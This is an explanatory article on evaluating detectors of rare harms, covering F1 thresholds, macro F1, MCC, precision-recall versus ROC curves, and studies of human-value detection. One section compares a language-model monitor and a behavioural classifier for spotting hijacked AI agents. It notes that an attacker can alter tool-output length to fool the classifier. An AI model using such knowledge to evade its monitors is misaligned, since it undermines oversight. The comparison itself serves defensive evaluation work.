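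The threshold doesn't depend on how bad a miss is in either case. If missing a true case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the policy that minimizes expected harm is to flag everything with a probability above 10%, however well or poorly the detector performs elsewhere. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends replacing F1 with expected cost, in which the evaluator assigns a weight to each kind of error. On humility alone, detector B beats A if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, since B has 10 fewer misses and 30 more false alarms. Choosing these weights is uncomfortable when a miss means overlooking a person at risk, but using F1 also weights the errors, without anyone having chosen the weights.

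### What the average conceals

Macro F1 counts every category of harm equally, but that does not make it a reliable measure of performance on rare harms, because it can still hide complete failure on one of them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) cites this equal counting when it calls macro F1 over its 15 categories "a reliable proxy for tracking performance on rare, critical threats". Yet a guardrail with an F1 of 0.80 on 14 categories and zero on the fifteenth has a macro F1 of 0.747, almost the same as the 0.750 of a guardrail that scores 0.75 on all 15. If the fifteenth category is suicide, the first guardrail never correctly identifies it. The paper also computes macro F1 only on text that is truly unsafe, so the score leaves out false alarms on harmless text, which would be nearly all the false alarms in real traffic.

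Macro F1 hides even more when the only classes are "safe" and "unsafe". *HazardAuditor* (2026), a guard model for AI agents that operate computers, has a macro F1 of 88.9% on a balanced set of 6,400 requests. It catches 96.5% of requests for malicious code but only 43.0% of those that would abuse computing resources. The paper reports both rates, but readers could not have inferred the gap from the macro F1 alone.

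A label with few true cases also makes the average unstable. If a detector flags as many sentences as there are true cases, replacing one false alarm with a hit raises that label's F1 by one divided by the number of true cases. The test set has 31 humility sentences and about 1,150 for societal security, so one humility sentence moves macro F1 as much as about 37 security sentences. Three lucky hits on humility would raise the average over 19 values by 0.005, which is more than the 0.003 gap between two of the models that Fang and colleagues trained, as measured on the main test set. If a label has four true cases, a detector that flags two sentences and happens to be right about both gets an F1 of 0.67, which adds 0.035 to the average.

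*Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) cites this instability as its reason for preferring micro F1. Micro F1 is more stable, but mostly because rare labels have little effect on it. The score for humility is uncertain because there are only 31 examples, and changing how scores are averaged doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

### Alternatives

**A table with one row per label** is the simplest way to show what macro F1 hides. It should list precision, recall and the number of true cases, because F1 alone doesn't show whether a detector mostly misses true cases or mostly raises false alarms. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), commercial moderation services get their highest F1 scores, 0.71 to 0.73, on posts about suicide attempts, but they do so by assigning that level too often.

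*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports mean recall and recall by risk level for a moderation system that sorts posts about hostility between men and women into four levels of risk. After a change in policy, mean recall fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. Recall on high-risk posts fell from 90.1% to 83.8%, but a rise on medium-risk posts offset most of that drop in the mean.

**Worst-label recall** is the lowest recall on any label. It is 0% for A, 5% for C and 50% for B, and higher recall on other labels cannot raise it. A model that flags everything scores 100%, so the metric needs to be paired with a check such as a minimum precision or a cap on the flag rate. It is also noisy. Finding 10 of 20 positive examples is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and the lowest of 19 recalls may be lowest only by chance. When one harm clearly matters most, it is better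 to name that label in advance and report its recall. *BanglaShield* (2026), a safety classifier for Bangla, does something similar by reporting the share of unsafe prompts that it passes as safe alongside its macro F1.

**Macro recall** averages recall over the labels and gives 47% for A, 48% for C and 62% for B. It does not depend on the base rates, and it was the only standard metric Opitz examined that had all five properties he tested for. But he analyzed tasks in which every item gets exactly one label, so over-flagging one class lowers recall on another. (With two classes, harmful and harmless, macro recall equals balanced accuracy.) A value detector can give a sentence several labels, so it could score 100% by putting all 19 on every sentence, unless the evaluator also counts recall on the sentences without each value. Opitz's geometric-mean variant, which multiplies the recalls together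 and takes the root, at least gives A a score of zero.

**The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)** measures the correlation between flags and true labels. It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for guessing:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) favours MCC because a high value requires good results in all four cells of the table, including the true negatives that F1 ignores. That advantage mostly disappears for rare harms, because when nearly everything is a true negative, MCC is close to the square root of precision times recall and behaves much like F1. For the invented detector of suicidal intent, MCC is 0.50, 0.36 and 0.22 at the high, middle and low thresholds. Like F1, it is highest at the high threshold, which misses half of the people at risk.

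MCC also depends on the base rate. At the middle threshold, it would be 0.81 on a test set that is half harmful. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) notes that MCC's advocates concede it may not be the best measure when the test data has an unrepresentative base rate or when comparing detectors across datasets. A test set enriched with examples of a rare harm has an unrepresentative base rate by design.

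## How well do current models detect rare human values?

Current models detect some rare human values fairly well and miss others almost completely, and a single macro F1 score doesn't show the difference. Most of the evidence comes from ValueEval'24, a competition in which teams had to identify the values each sentence of a text refers to (Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, 2024).

### The ValueEval'24 data

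The competition used the ValuesML collection, which contains 74,231 sentences from 2,648 documents. 90% of the sentences come from news articles and the rest from political manifestos. The organizers used 44,758 sentences for training, 14,904 for validation (choosing settings such as thresholds) and 14,569 for testing, and kept all sentences from the same document in the same set. About half of the sentences express no value, and only 6% express more than one.

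Base rates in the test set range from 7.90% for societal security to 0.21% for humility, and eight of the 19 values are below 2%. Humility has 107 training sentences, 43 validation sentences and 31 test sentences (30 by a later count). The studies below all use the English version of the data. Only 14% of its sentences were originally in English, and the rest are machine translations from eight other languages.

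### The effect of one threshold

In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso trained DeBERTa, a fairly small language model suited to classification, to estimate the probability that a sentence expresses each of the 19 values. They trained it three times from different random starting points and averaged the scores. With the usual threshold of 0.5, its macro F1 was 0.282.

Yeste, Coll-Ardanuy and Rosso (2024), in *Philo of Alexandria at Touché*, describe the best official English entry in the competition, which paired a similar classifier with a second model that judges whether a value is attained. That entry scored about 0.28, so the plain classifier was already level with it. (Other teams worked across all nine languages, among them Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, so 0.28 is a record for the English runs only.)

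Yeste and Rosso then tried a range of thresholds on the validation set, kept the one with the highest macro F1, and applied it unchanged to the test set. A threshold of about 0.30 raised macro F1 to 0.315 without retraining. The same procedure raised the macro F1 of another classifier, RoBERTa, from 0.267 to 0.309.

| System | Macro F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa, threshold 0.5 | 0.282 |
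| DeBERTa, tuned threshold | 0.315 |
| The same, with the two previous sentences | 0.317 |
| The same, with psychological word counts | 0.320 |
| The same, with the topics of the text | 0.320 |
| Three DeBERTa detectors averaged | 0.332 |
| Best single language model of 7–9 billion parameters | 0.238 |
| Two versions of that language model combined | 0.277 |

A threshold of 0.5 misses rare values because they need far more evidence to reach it. Before considering the wording, the odds that a sentence expresses humility are about 1 to 475, so the wording has to multiply those odds by 475 to reach a probability of 0.5. For societal security, a factor of 12 is enough. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 makes both values easier to detect, but humility still requires a factor of about 200, compared with about 5 for societal security.

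The rule is that the best threshold is half the highest achievable F1, so a threshold of 0.30 suits a value on which the detector can reach an F1 of about 0.6. Using one threshold for all values therefore favours those the detector already handles well.

Humility contributed at most 0.001 of the 0.033 rise in average F1, because its own F1 after tuning is only 0.021. That is roughly what would result if one of the three training runs correctly flagged a single humility sentence and the other two found none.

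Extra information about each sentence made little difference. Yeste and Rosso added the two preceding sentences, the topics of the text, or counts from LIWC-22, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. The average gains over the tuned detector were between 0.002 and 0.005, and each addition lowered performance in at least one of the three training runs. Comparing a tuned detector that uses one of these features with an untuned detector that doesn't could easily make the feature appear to add 0.038, when nearly all of that gain came from tuning the threshold.

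Averaging the probabilities of three detectors gave the study's best score, 0.332, which is 0.012 higher than the best of the three achieved alone. The gain is small, but it held up when Yeste and Rosso resampled the test sentences. Averaging also triples the computation required.

Of four open language models tested, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, Gemma 2 9B scored highest. It reached 0.238 with 20 worked examples in its prompt and a filter to remove sentences unlikely to express any value. Combining it with a version of Gemma trained on the task raised the score to 0.277. Results depended heavily on the prompt. Ministral 8B's validation score ranged from 0.087 to 0.177 across four prompts, and three of the four models did best when the prompt included a one-line definition of each value.

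### Scarce values and diffuse values

Values that appear more often are generally easier to detect, though several values don't fit this pattern. With the tuned threshold, the six values with frequencies above 4% have an average F1 of 0.402, and the eight with frequencies below 2% average 0.238. Some of this gap is due to F1 itself, which falls with the base rate even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

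| Value | Base rate in the test set | Training sentences | F1, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature (preserving the environment) | 2.01% | 918 | 0.578 |
| Tradition | 1.35% | 537 | 0.466 |
| Self-direction in action (freedom to decide what one does) | 3.51% | 1,616 | 0.218 |
| Interpersonal conformity (not upsetting or harming others) | 1.34% | 604 | 0.151 |
| Humility | 0.21% | 107 | 0.021 |

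Nature and tradition have the highest F1 scores of all 19 values, which Yeste and Rosso attribute to distinctive vocabulary. Sentences about nature mention the climate or conservation, and sentences about tradition mention religion, customs or heritage. A detector can therefore learn them from a few hundred examples. Nature's low base rate also lowers its F1 score. If precision and recall are equal, the same detector would have an F1 of about 0.69 at societal security's base rate.

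Tradition and interpersonal conformity have nearly the same base rate and similar numbers of training sentences, but tradition's F1 is three times as high. Scarcity cannot explain that difference. It probably arises because people express interpersonal conformity in many ways, often without stating it. Self-direction in action has three times as many training sentences as tradition but less than half its F1.

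This also explains why word counts helped so little. They mainly help with values that have a characteristic vocabulary, and DeBERTa already detects those values.

Humility is both scarce and diffuse, so we can't tell from its score alone which problem matters more. Yeste and Rosso think more labelled examples would plausibly help models detect it, whereas detection of self-direction in action seems limited by how people express that value. More examples may not be enough, though, since interpersonal conformity scored only 0.151 with some 600 training sentences. Finding 600 humility sentences at the current rate would mean labelling about 250,000 sentences, more than five times the present training set.

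Yeste and Rosso found that, after adjusting for how common each value is, their best detector confused values more often when they were close together on Schwartz's circle. Interpersonal conformity and humility were one of the pairs it confused most. Annotators often mark only one dominant value in a sentence, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. Macro F1 still counts them as full errors, and penalizes confusing humility with interpersonal conformity as much as confusing it with hedonism.

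### Why translated sentences seemed easier

Because most of the data is machine-translated, Yeste and Rosso checked whether translation made values harder to detect. They divided the test set by original language and scored the tuned detector on each part. Unexpectedly, it did better on translated sentences (macro F1 of 0.320) than on sentences originally written in English (0.254).

Values are rarer in the original English sentences than in the translated ones. In the original English set, 28.3% of sentences express any value, compared with 54.4% in the translated set. The average base rate across the 19 values is 1.56% in the original English sentences and 3.29% in the translated ones. That difference alone could produce a gap of this size. For example, a hypothetical detector with a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 2% on both sets would have an F1 of 0.23 at the lower base rate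 and 0.32 at the higher one, even though it is no better at reading translated text.

To test this, Yeste and Rosso drew 1,000 samples of translated sentences, matching the English set on the number of values per sentence. The advantage of translated text disappeared. The matched samples scored 0.001, 0.011 and 0.032 below the English sentences in the three training runs, and in two of those runs the English score was within the range expected from resampling. They found no evidence that translation worsens detection, but they do not claim that it makes no difference.

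That conclusion is appropriately modest, because the matching equalized how many values the sentences express but not which ones, and it could not adjust for differences in newspapers, topics or annotation teams. The English set is also small, at 2,005 sentences. At its usual base rate, humility would appear in about four of them, so detecting one or two could noticeably change the average.

Scores by original language ranged from 0.231 for Italian to 0.361 for Hebrew. Without matched base rates, nobody can tell how much of that range reflects the detector's ability.

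### Filters and hierarchies

If half of the sentences express no value, it seems sensible to remove them before looking for specific values. Yeste and Rosso built a filter that detects whether a sentence expresses any value, with an F1 of 0.73. Flagging every sentence would already give an F1 of 0.67, because 51% of the sentences express a value, so 0.73 is less impressive next to 0.315 than it sounds.

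The filter did not help. A DeBERTa detector with the filter had a macro F1 of 0.302, compared with 0.316 for one with the same added features and no filter. For a given detector and threshold, a filter can lower recall but cannot raise it, because it can discard sentences that the detector would have labeled correctly. Rare values have few true cases, so each missed case lowers their recall more.

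In their study of higher-order values, Yeste and Rosso tried a finer version of this idea, using Schwartz's broader groups of values. A first stage predicts which groups a sentence belongs to, and a second stage can assign only values from those groups. This brought no reliable gain either, and in several groups it did significantly worse than detecting the values directly.

In that study, the any-value filter did not improve macro F1 on the full test set for a pair of broad groups, growth and self-protection. The system scored 0.58 with or without it. On the validation set, macro F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the researchers scored only the sentences that passed the filter. The filter had removed many sentences without values, which raised the base rates, and any sentence it had wrongly removed no longer counted as a miss.

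The openness group gives the best indication of how well the detectors found rare values, because its four values include hedonism and self-direction in thought, two of the rarest in the data. The best direct detector had a macro F1 of 0.240 on this group, and the best one restricted by group had 0.235. Averaging several detectors raised the score only to 0.241, although it gave significant gains in three other groups. Tuning thresholds can also lower scores when examples are scarce. In detecting openness and its opposite, conservation, tuned thresholds lowered the baseline's macro F1 from 0.42 to 0.38, probably because they fitted chance features of the validation set.

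### More context and larger models

A sentence such as "They have done this for generations" may express the value of tradition or no value at all, depending on the surrounding text. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, therefore gave detectors the sentence alone, the sentence with up to two others on each side, or the whole document. They also tried adding two short passages from a collection of 58, which define the values, explain how to label them, or contrast similar ones. They compared two sizes of a newer DeBERTa with three language models of 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters. The language models received definitions of the values but no training on the task or worked examples.

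The smaller DeBERTa's macro F1 rose from 0.260 with the sentence alone to 0.285 with the full document, and to 0.314 when it also received the added passages. Language models did worse with the full document than with the sentence alone, and their highest macro F1 in any set-up was 0.241.

When Yeste and Rosso retrained the smaller DeBERTa with passages chosen at random from the collection, it improved almost as much as it had with passages chosen for each sentence. It seems to have benefited mostly from seeing explanations of the values during training. Gemma 3 12B, which had no such training, improved reliably only when the passages were relevant to the sentence.

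Rare values gained from the passages. With full documents, the eight values below 2% improved by an average of 0.028, compared with 0.020 for the six above 4%. Among the rare values, face, the wish to protect one's public image, rose by 0.060, while tradition hardly changed and humility fell by 0.005.

The effect of the full document on individual values is harder to judge. The reported gains are largest for hedonism (0.100), face (0.089) and tradition (0.086), and small for humility (0.019). But the gains average 0.048 across all 19 values, while the reported rise in macro F1, which should equal that average, is only 0.025. The sizes of the individual gains are therefore unreliable.

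For the rarest values, the best results often came from the language models:

| Value | Base rate | Best F1 in any set-up | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 0.21% | 0.179 | Qwen2.5 72B |
| Hedonism | 0.86% | 0.341 | Mistral Large 123B |
| Self-direction in thought | 1.17% | 0.156 | Qwen2.5 72B |
| Tolerance | 1.17% | 0.262 | Smaller DeBERTa |
| Interpersonal conformity | 1.34% | 0.133 | Larger DeBERTa |
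| Tradition | 1.35% | 0.458 | Smaller DeBERTa |

Macro F1 doesn't show this pattern, because every language model scores below the best DeBERTa on it. The pattern makes sense if a scarcity of examples is part of the problem, because a model that can already recognize humility doesn't have to learn it from 107 sentences.

The evidence for that is still thin. Each figure in the table is the best of 34 combinations of model and input, chosen using the test results, which favours lucky scores on values with few true cases. For humility, a score of 0.179 could mean five correct flags out of 26 or ten out of 82, which would be very different detectors. The comparison also puts DeBERTa at a disadvantage. It used one threshold of 0.18 for all 19 values, which is probably far too high for humility, while the language models listed the values they found.

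Adding context improved a detector that started from a lower score, but it has not yet produced a better detector overall. The best macro F1 in the context study was 0.314, no higher than the 0.315 that Yeste and Rosso had obtained from single sentences with an older DeBERTa and a tuned threshold. Their detector also scored slightly higher than all 34 combinations in the context study on tradition, interpersonal conformity and self-direction in action.

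These studies tested open language models from 2024 and 2025, not the frontier models of 2026. Yeste and Rosso describe the scores of the three larger models as a lower bound, since worked examples, better prompts or training could improve them. So the results are weak evidence about how well the strongest current models detect rare values.

### Using the circle of values

Detectors usually decide on each value separately, although Schwartz's theory implies that some combinations are more plausible than others. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, added a step that chooses a sentence's values together. It starts from DeBERTa's probabilities, favours pairs of values that are close together on Schwartz's circle of values, and penalizes opposing pairs. It can still assign opposing values to the same sentence if the evidence is strong enough.

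This step changed the labels of about 357 of the 14,569 test sentences. The resulting label combinations fitted the theory better, and the improvement did not appear when the researchers put the values in random order around the circle. Macro F1 rose only from 0.2934 to 0.2943, a difference that chance could easily explain. The change was small partly because the researchers had chosen settings to improve coherence while keeping macro F1 almost unchanged.

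The study reports no F1 for individual values, so it offers no evidence that detection of rare values improved. A large improvement is unlikely because the step can only choose among values that DeBERTa already gives some probability. For example, it could add humility to a sentence about not offending others only if DeBERTa had already given humility some probability.

### Detectors of moral foundations

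Much of the earlier work on moral language uses moral foundations theory, which divides morality into a few broad concerns such as care, fairness and authority. These categories are fewer and broader than Schwartz's 19 values, so each tends to have more examples. Even so, Yeste and Rosso report in their review of this work that trained classifiers still struggle when the moral language is subtle or implicit, although they outperform methods that only look up words in a moral dictionary.

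According to the same review, adding dictionary counts to a trained classifier has produced small but consistent gains in this field, especially for rare foundations. Yeste and Rosso found no reliable gain for Schwartz's values. The difference may be real, because a foundation such as care has a fairly recognizable vocabulary. It may also come from the threshold. If dictionary counts raise a classifier's probabilities for a rare foundation, the classifier will find more cases at a threshold of 0.5, even if a lower threshold would have found them without the counts. Tuning the threshold both with and without the counts would distinguish the two explanations.

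## Do precision-recall curves solve the problem?

Precision-recall curves solve part of the problem because they reveal false alarms that AUROC can hide when true cases are rare. But average precision, the usual one-number summary of these curves, changes with the base rate and depends mostly on the items a detector scores highest. Whether that emphasis is right depends on how people will use the detector.

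### Two curves from one ranking

Suppose a detector scores ten messages. Two show suicidal intent, and they have the second and fifth highest scores. Lowering the threshold to flag one more message produces a new set of outcomes each time.

| Messages flagged | True cases found | False alarms | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
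| 3 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Each threshold with nonzero recall gives one point on each curve, so the two curves contain the same information on a given test set, as Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. They also proved that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, the same is true of their precision-recall curves. The areas under the curves can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the curves cross.

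AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the share of pairs of one true case and one harmless message in which the true case ranks higher. The higher-ranked true case outranks seven of the eight harmless messages and the other outranks five, so AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each true case's position, here (50% + 40%) / 2, or 0.45.

A detector that ranks messages at random has an AUROC of about 0.5 at any base rate, but its average precision is about equal to the base rate, because any batch it flags contains true cases at roughly that rate. In small test sets, its average precision is slightly higher. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives expected values of 0.512 at a 50% base rate and 0.011 at 1%. An average precision of 0.30 is therefore worse than guessing when half of the messages are true cases, but 15 times the chance level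 when 2% are. For this reason, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends always reporting the base rate next to the score.

If each harmless message in the example appeared ten times, average precision would fall from 0.45 to 0.08, even though the detector would be no worse at telling the messages apart. AUROC would still be 0.75.

### The case for precision-recall curves

When harmless items vastly outnumber true cases, a large increase in false alarms barely changes the false positive rate. Davis and Goadrich illustrate this with two rankings of 20 true cases and 2,000 negatives. The first ranks more than half of the true cases very high. Its AUROC is 0.813 and its area under the precision-recall curve is 0.514. The second has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.038.

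Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.8. The score distributions they used imply these false positive rates:

| Detector | False positive rate at 50% recall | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Good at the top of the ranking | 6% | 66% |
| Good lower down | 16% | 44% |

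With 1,000 true cases and 10,000 negatives, the detector that is good at the top of its ranking produces about 600 false alarms when it finds half of the true cases, while the other produces about 1,600. This difference is obvious from the precision-recall curves but not from the AUROCs, which are identical. But the second detector is the better choice for finding 90% of the true cases.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared five programs that search a worm's genome for a type of gene, using a test set with a base rate of 0.8%. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106, compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro.

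AUROC is least informative when only very low false positive rates are usable. The part of the ROC curve with a false positive rate below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area. If one detector finds 90% of true cases within that limit and another finds 30%, this part of the curve adds less than 0.01 to the difference between their AUROCs.

### Which mistakes each measure rewards fixing

Many researchers have concluded that average precision is simply the better measure when true cases are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong. They start by writing both measures in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each true case in turn, note the false positive rate and the flag rate, and average over the true cases:

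AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false positive rate / flag rate)

In the ten-message example, the false positive rates are 1/8 and 3/8, which average 0.25 and give an AUROC of 0.75. Dividing these rates by the flag rates, 2/10 and 5/10, gives 0.625 and 0.75, which average 0.6875. Multiplying that average by 0.8, the share of negatives, gives 0.55, so average precision is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, as before. Average precision differs from AUROC only in the division by the flag rate and in the base rate, which is the same for every detector on a given test set. The flag rate is smallest at the top of the ranking, so false alarms there reduce average precision the most.

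McDermott and colleagues then ask how much each measure improves when a detector corrects one mistake, which they define as a negative ranked immediately above a true case. The example contains two such mistakes:

| Correction | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Swap the messages in positions 1 and 2 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Swap the messages in positions 4 and 5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

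They proved that, in general, every such correction raises AUROC by the same amount, but corrections higher in the ranking raise average precision more. Which behaviour is preferable depends on whether the people using the detector care more about mistakes near the top, not on rarity.

This emphasis can also favour one group of people over another. If true cases are much rarer in one group and the detector's probabilities for it are well calibrated, few items from that group will get high scores, so the top of the ranking will come mostly from the other group. McDermott and colleagues proved that as the base rate in the group with rarer cases approaches zero, the correction that raises average precision most is almost certain to involve two items from the other group. Choosing a suicide-risk detector by average precision could therefore favour one that works best in the language with the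 most cases.

To test this, they created artificial data with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made the correction that most improved the chosen measure. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups about equally, while choosing by average precision mainly helped the 5% group. In a more realistic version, they shuffled the ranking slightly at each step and kept the best of 15 shuffles. Choosing by average precision then made the ranking in the 1% group worse than at the start. These simulations show that the harm is possible but give little evidence of its usual size. The shuffled version had 100 items per group, so the 1% group had only about one true case.

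The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. As the base rates diverged, average precision increasingly favoured the group with more true cases, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across the eight comparisons. The effect was mild, and the base rates differed by much less than the fivefold gap in the simulations.

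McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called average precision the better measure for rare cases. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. The work most often miscited was by Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at the precision-recall curve but did not recommend ranking models by the area under it. Papers still make the general claim, for example *VAE-Inf* (2026), which introduces a method for classifying rare cases.

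### When the top of the list matters

McDermott and colleagues recommend average precision when false alarms are much worse than missed cases and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests. For early cancer screening, they recommend AUROC. Missing a case is so harmful that the threshold will be low, and corrections near the top of the ranking will not change which patients the screening misses.

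By that reasoning, AUROC should also suit a detector of suicidal intent, but the argument weakens when cases are very rare and a human must review each flag. If reviewers can read 5,000 of a million daily messages, the threshold has to be in the top 0.5% of the ranking, however harmful a missed case is. Improving the order of messages below that point helps nobody, yet it raises AUROC as much as the same improvement above it would. If a flag only routes the message to a more careful model, the threshold can be much lower and AUROC becomes more relevant. Even then, AUROC weights all mistakes equally, although those lower in the ranking matter more.

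*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) compares models for detecting a rare heart condition in a collection with 471 negatives for every true case. It uses average precision to choose between them because screening relies on the highest-ranked results, and it also reports AUROC.

Some statisticians defend AUROC more firmly. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They argue that it measures how well a model separates people with and without a disease, and that even a high AUROC can't establish that the model is useful. They recommend measuring usefulness separately, and object that average precision mixes separation with usefulness and ignores true negatives.

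*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which the same point on a ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 87% when there were nine negatives per true case and 39% when there were 99. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from the curve. This supports using the ROC curve, but it is a weaker argument for AUROC, because nobody can recover a point on the curve from the area under it.

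Average precision has the same limitation. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports on a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus. It warns that neither number shows how many false alarms clinicians would face at the real base rate.

### Average precision at a chosen base rate

Richardson and colleagues tried three ways to make average precision comparable across base rates: subtracting the base rate from the score, dividing the score by the base rate, and rescaling the score. None of them worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each detector's curve.

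Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, instead adjust precision at every threshold before averaging. If π is the base rate in the test set and π₀ is the one of interest, then

adjusted precision = TP / (TP + w · FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

This is Bayes' rule applied at each point on the curve. In the ten-message example, lowering the base rate from 20% to 2.4% makes w equal to 10, so each false alarm counts as ten. Average precision falls to 0.08, the same as when we copy every harmless message ten times.

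Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They randomly deleted transactions until the data had the desired base rate and repeated this 1,000 times. The average result closely matched the formula. But deleting data makes estimates noisier than using the formula does. In an earlier version of their study of hijacked AI agents, Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacked sessions to reach a 2% attack rate, and one detector's confidence interval was about two and a half times as wide as with the formula.

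The choice of π₀ can change which detector comes out best. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets using several measures. Across all the datasets, most of which were fairly balanced, the measures largely agreed, with average rank correlations of at least 0.81. On the four datasets with base rates below 1%, they often disagreed about the best model. There, average precision adjusted to a 50% base rate ranked models more like AUROC than like ordinary average precision. Adjusting to 50% therefore removes the extra weight on false alarms that was the reason for using average precision. Siblini and colleagues recommend a realistic rate, or the lowest one expected when planning for the worst case. (*Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies the same adjustment to F1 in research on language models.)

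The formula cannot make up for a shortage of harmless examples. Abbasi and colleagues' test pool had 825 harmless sessions. If none of them scored higher than half of the attacks, precision at 50% recall would be 100% at any attack rate. If one did, precision would be 29% at an attack rate of 0.1%. They therefore reported average precision only for attack rates of 1% and above.

### A disagreement between three measures

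Two of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested show how much the choice of measure matters. One is AlignmentCheck, the language-model monitor, running on Llama 3.3 70B. For this comparison, it scored each session by the highest probability of hijacking it assigned to any step. The other is a logistic regression that uses ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of tool calls and the length of the tools' outputs, but not the tools' names. Both use thresholds set on the training attacks, which in the monitor's case replaces its own decision rule.

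| Measure | Language-model monitor | Behavioural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | **0.856** | 0.830 |
| Average precision at a 1% attack rate | 0.048 | **0.098** |
| Average precision at a 2% attack rate | 0.089 | **0.152** |
| Recall at the fixed threshold | 76.9% | **79.5%** |
| False positive rate at the fixed threshold | **17.3%** | 28.4% |
| Precision at the fixed threshold, 2% attack rate | **8.3%** | 5.4% |

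The monitor has the higher AUROC and the higher precision at the fixed threshold, but the classifier has the higher average precision. The attack rate doesn't explain these different rankings, because the classifier has the higher average precision at attack rates of both 1% and 2%. At the fixed threshold, the monitor's ratio of recall to false positive rate is 4.4 and the classifier's is 2.8, so the monitor is more precise at any attack rate.

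All three results can be true because the detectors' curves cross. The classifier's highest-scoring sessions include a larger share of real attacks, which raises its average precision. Further down the ranking, the monitor separates attacks from harmless sessions better. The fixed threshold falls in that region because it is low enough to catch more than three quarters of attacks. AUROC measures performance across the whole ranking, and the monitor is slightly better overall.

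The published figures show roughly how large the difference is. At a 1% attack rate, the classifier's precision is 2.7% at the fixed threshold and averages about 12% over stricter thresholds. The monitor's precision is 4.3% at the fixed threshold and averages only 5–6% over stricter ones. Raising the monitor's threshold therefore removes true alerts almost as fast as false ones. This is probably because the language model gives very high probabilities to steps in many harmless sessions as well as in attacked ones, so the highest scores do little to distinguish them.

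On this benchmark, an analyst with time to read only a handful of alerts would do better with the classifier. An analyst who needed to catch three quarters of attacks would prefer the monitor, which would produce 185 alerts per 1,000 sessions when 2% are attacks. But the classifier's advantage may not carry over to real use. The classifier relies heavily on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can change, and on the AgentDojo benchmark its AUROC was 0.482, no better than chance, compared with 0.930 for the monitor. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting all three kinds of measure at stated attack rates, along with the mix of harmless sessions.

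### Recall within a limit on false alarms

A team that knows how many false alarms it can handle can measure recall within that limit. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is one point on the ROC curve, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. Abbasi and colleagues note that the developers of LlamaFirewall, the security software that includes AlignmentCheck, report recall at a false positive rate of 1%. For a harm with a base rate of 0.1%, that rate still allows about ten false alarms for every true case.

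Richardson and colleagues prefer the area under the first part of the ROC curve, up to a false positive rate of 10%. This partial area distinguished two simulated detectors with the same full AUROC, and it did not change with the base rate. But a 10% limit is far too high for rare harms, because at a base rate of 0.1% it would allow about 100 false alarms per true case.

The limit can also be a number of alerts. Saito and Rehmsmeier mention ROC50, which counts the true cases found before the fiftieth false alarm. *VAE-Inf* flags as many items as there are true cases, for example the top 0.17% of card transactions. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead maximizes recall while keeping the share of flags that are false below a chosen level. These limits match a review team's work more closely, but the resulting recall depends on the base rate, so the test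 must use or simulate a realistic one.

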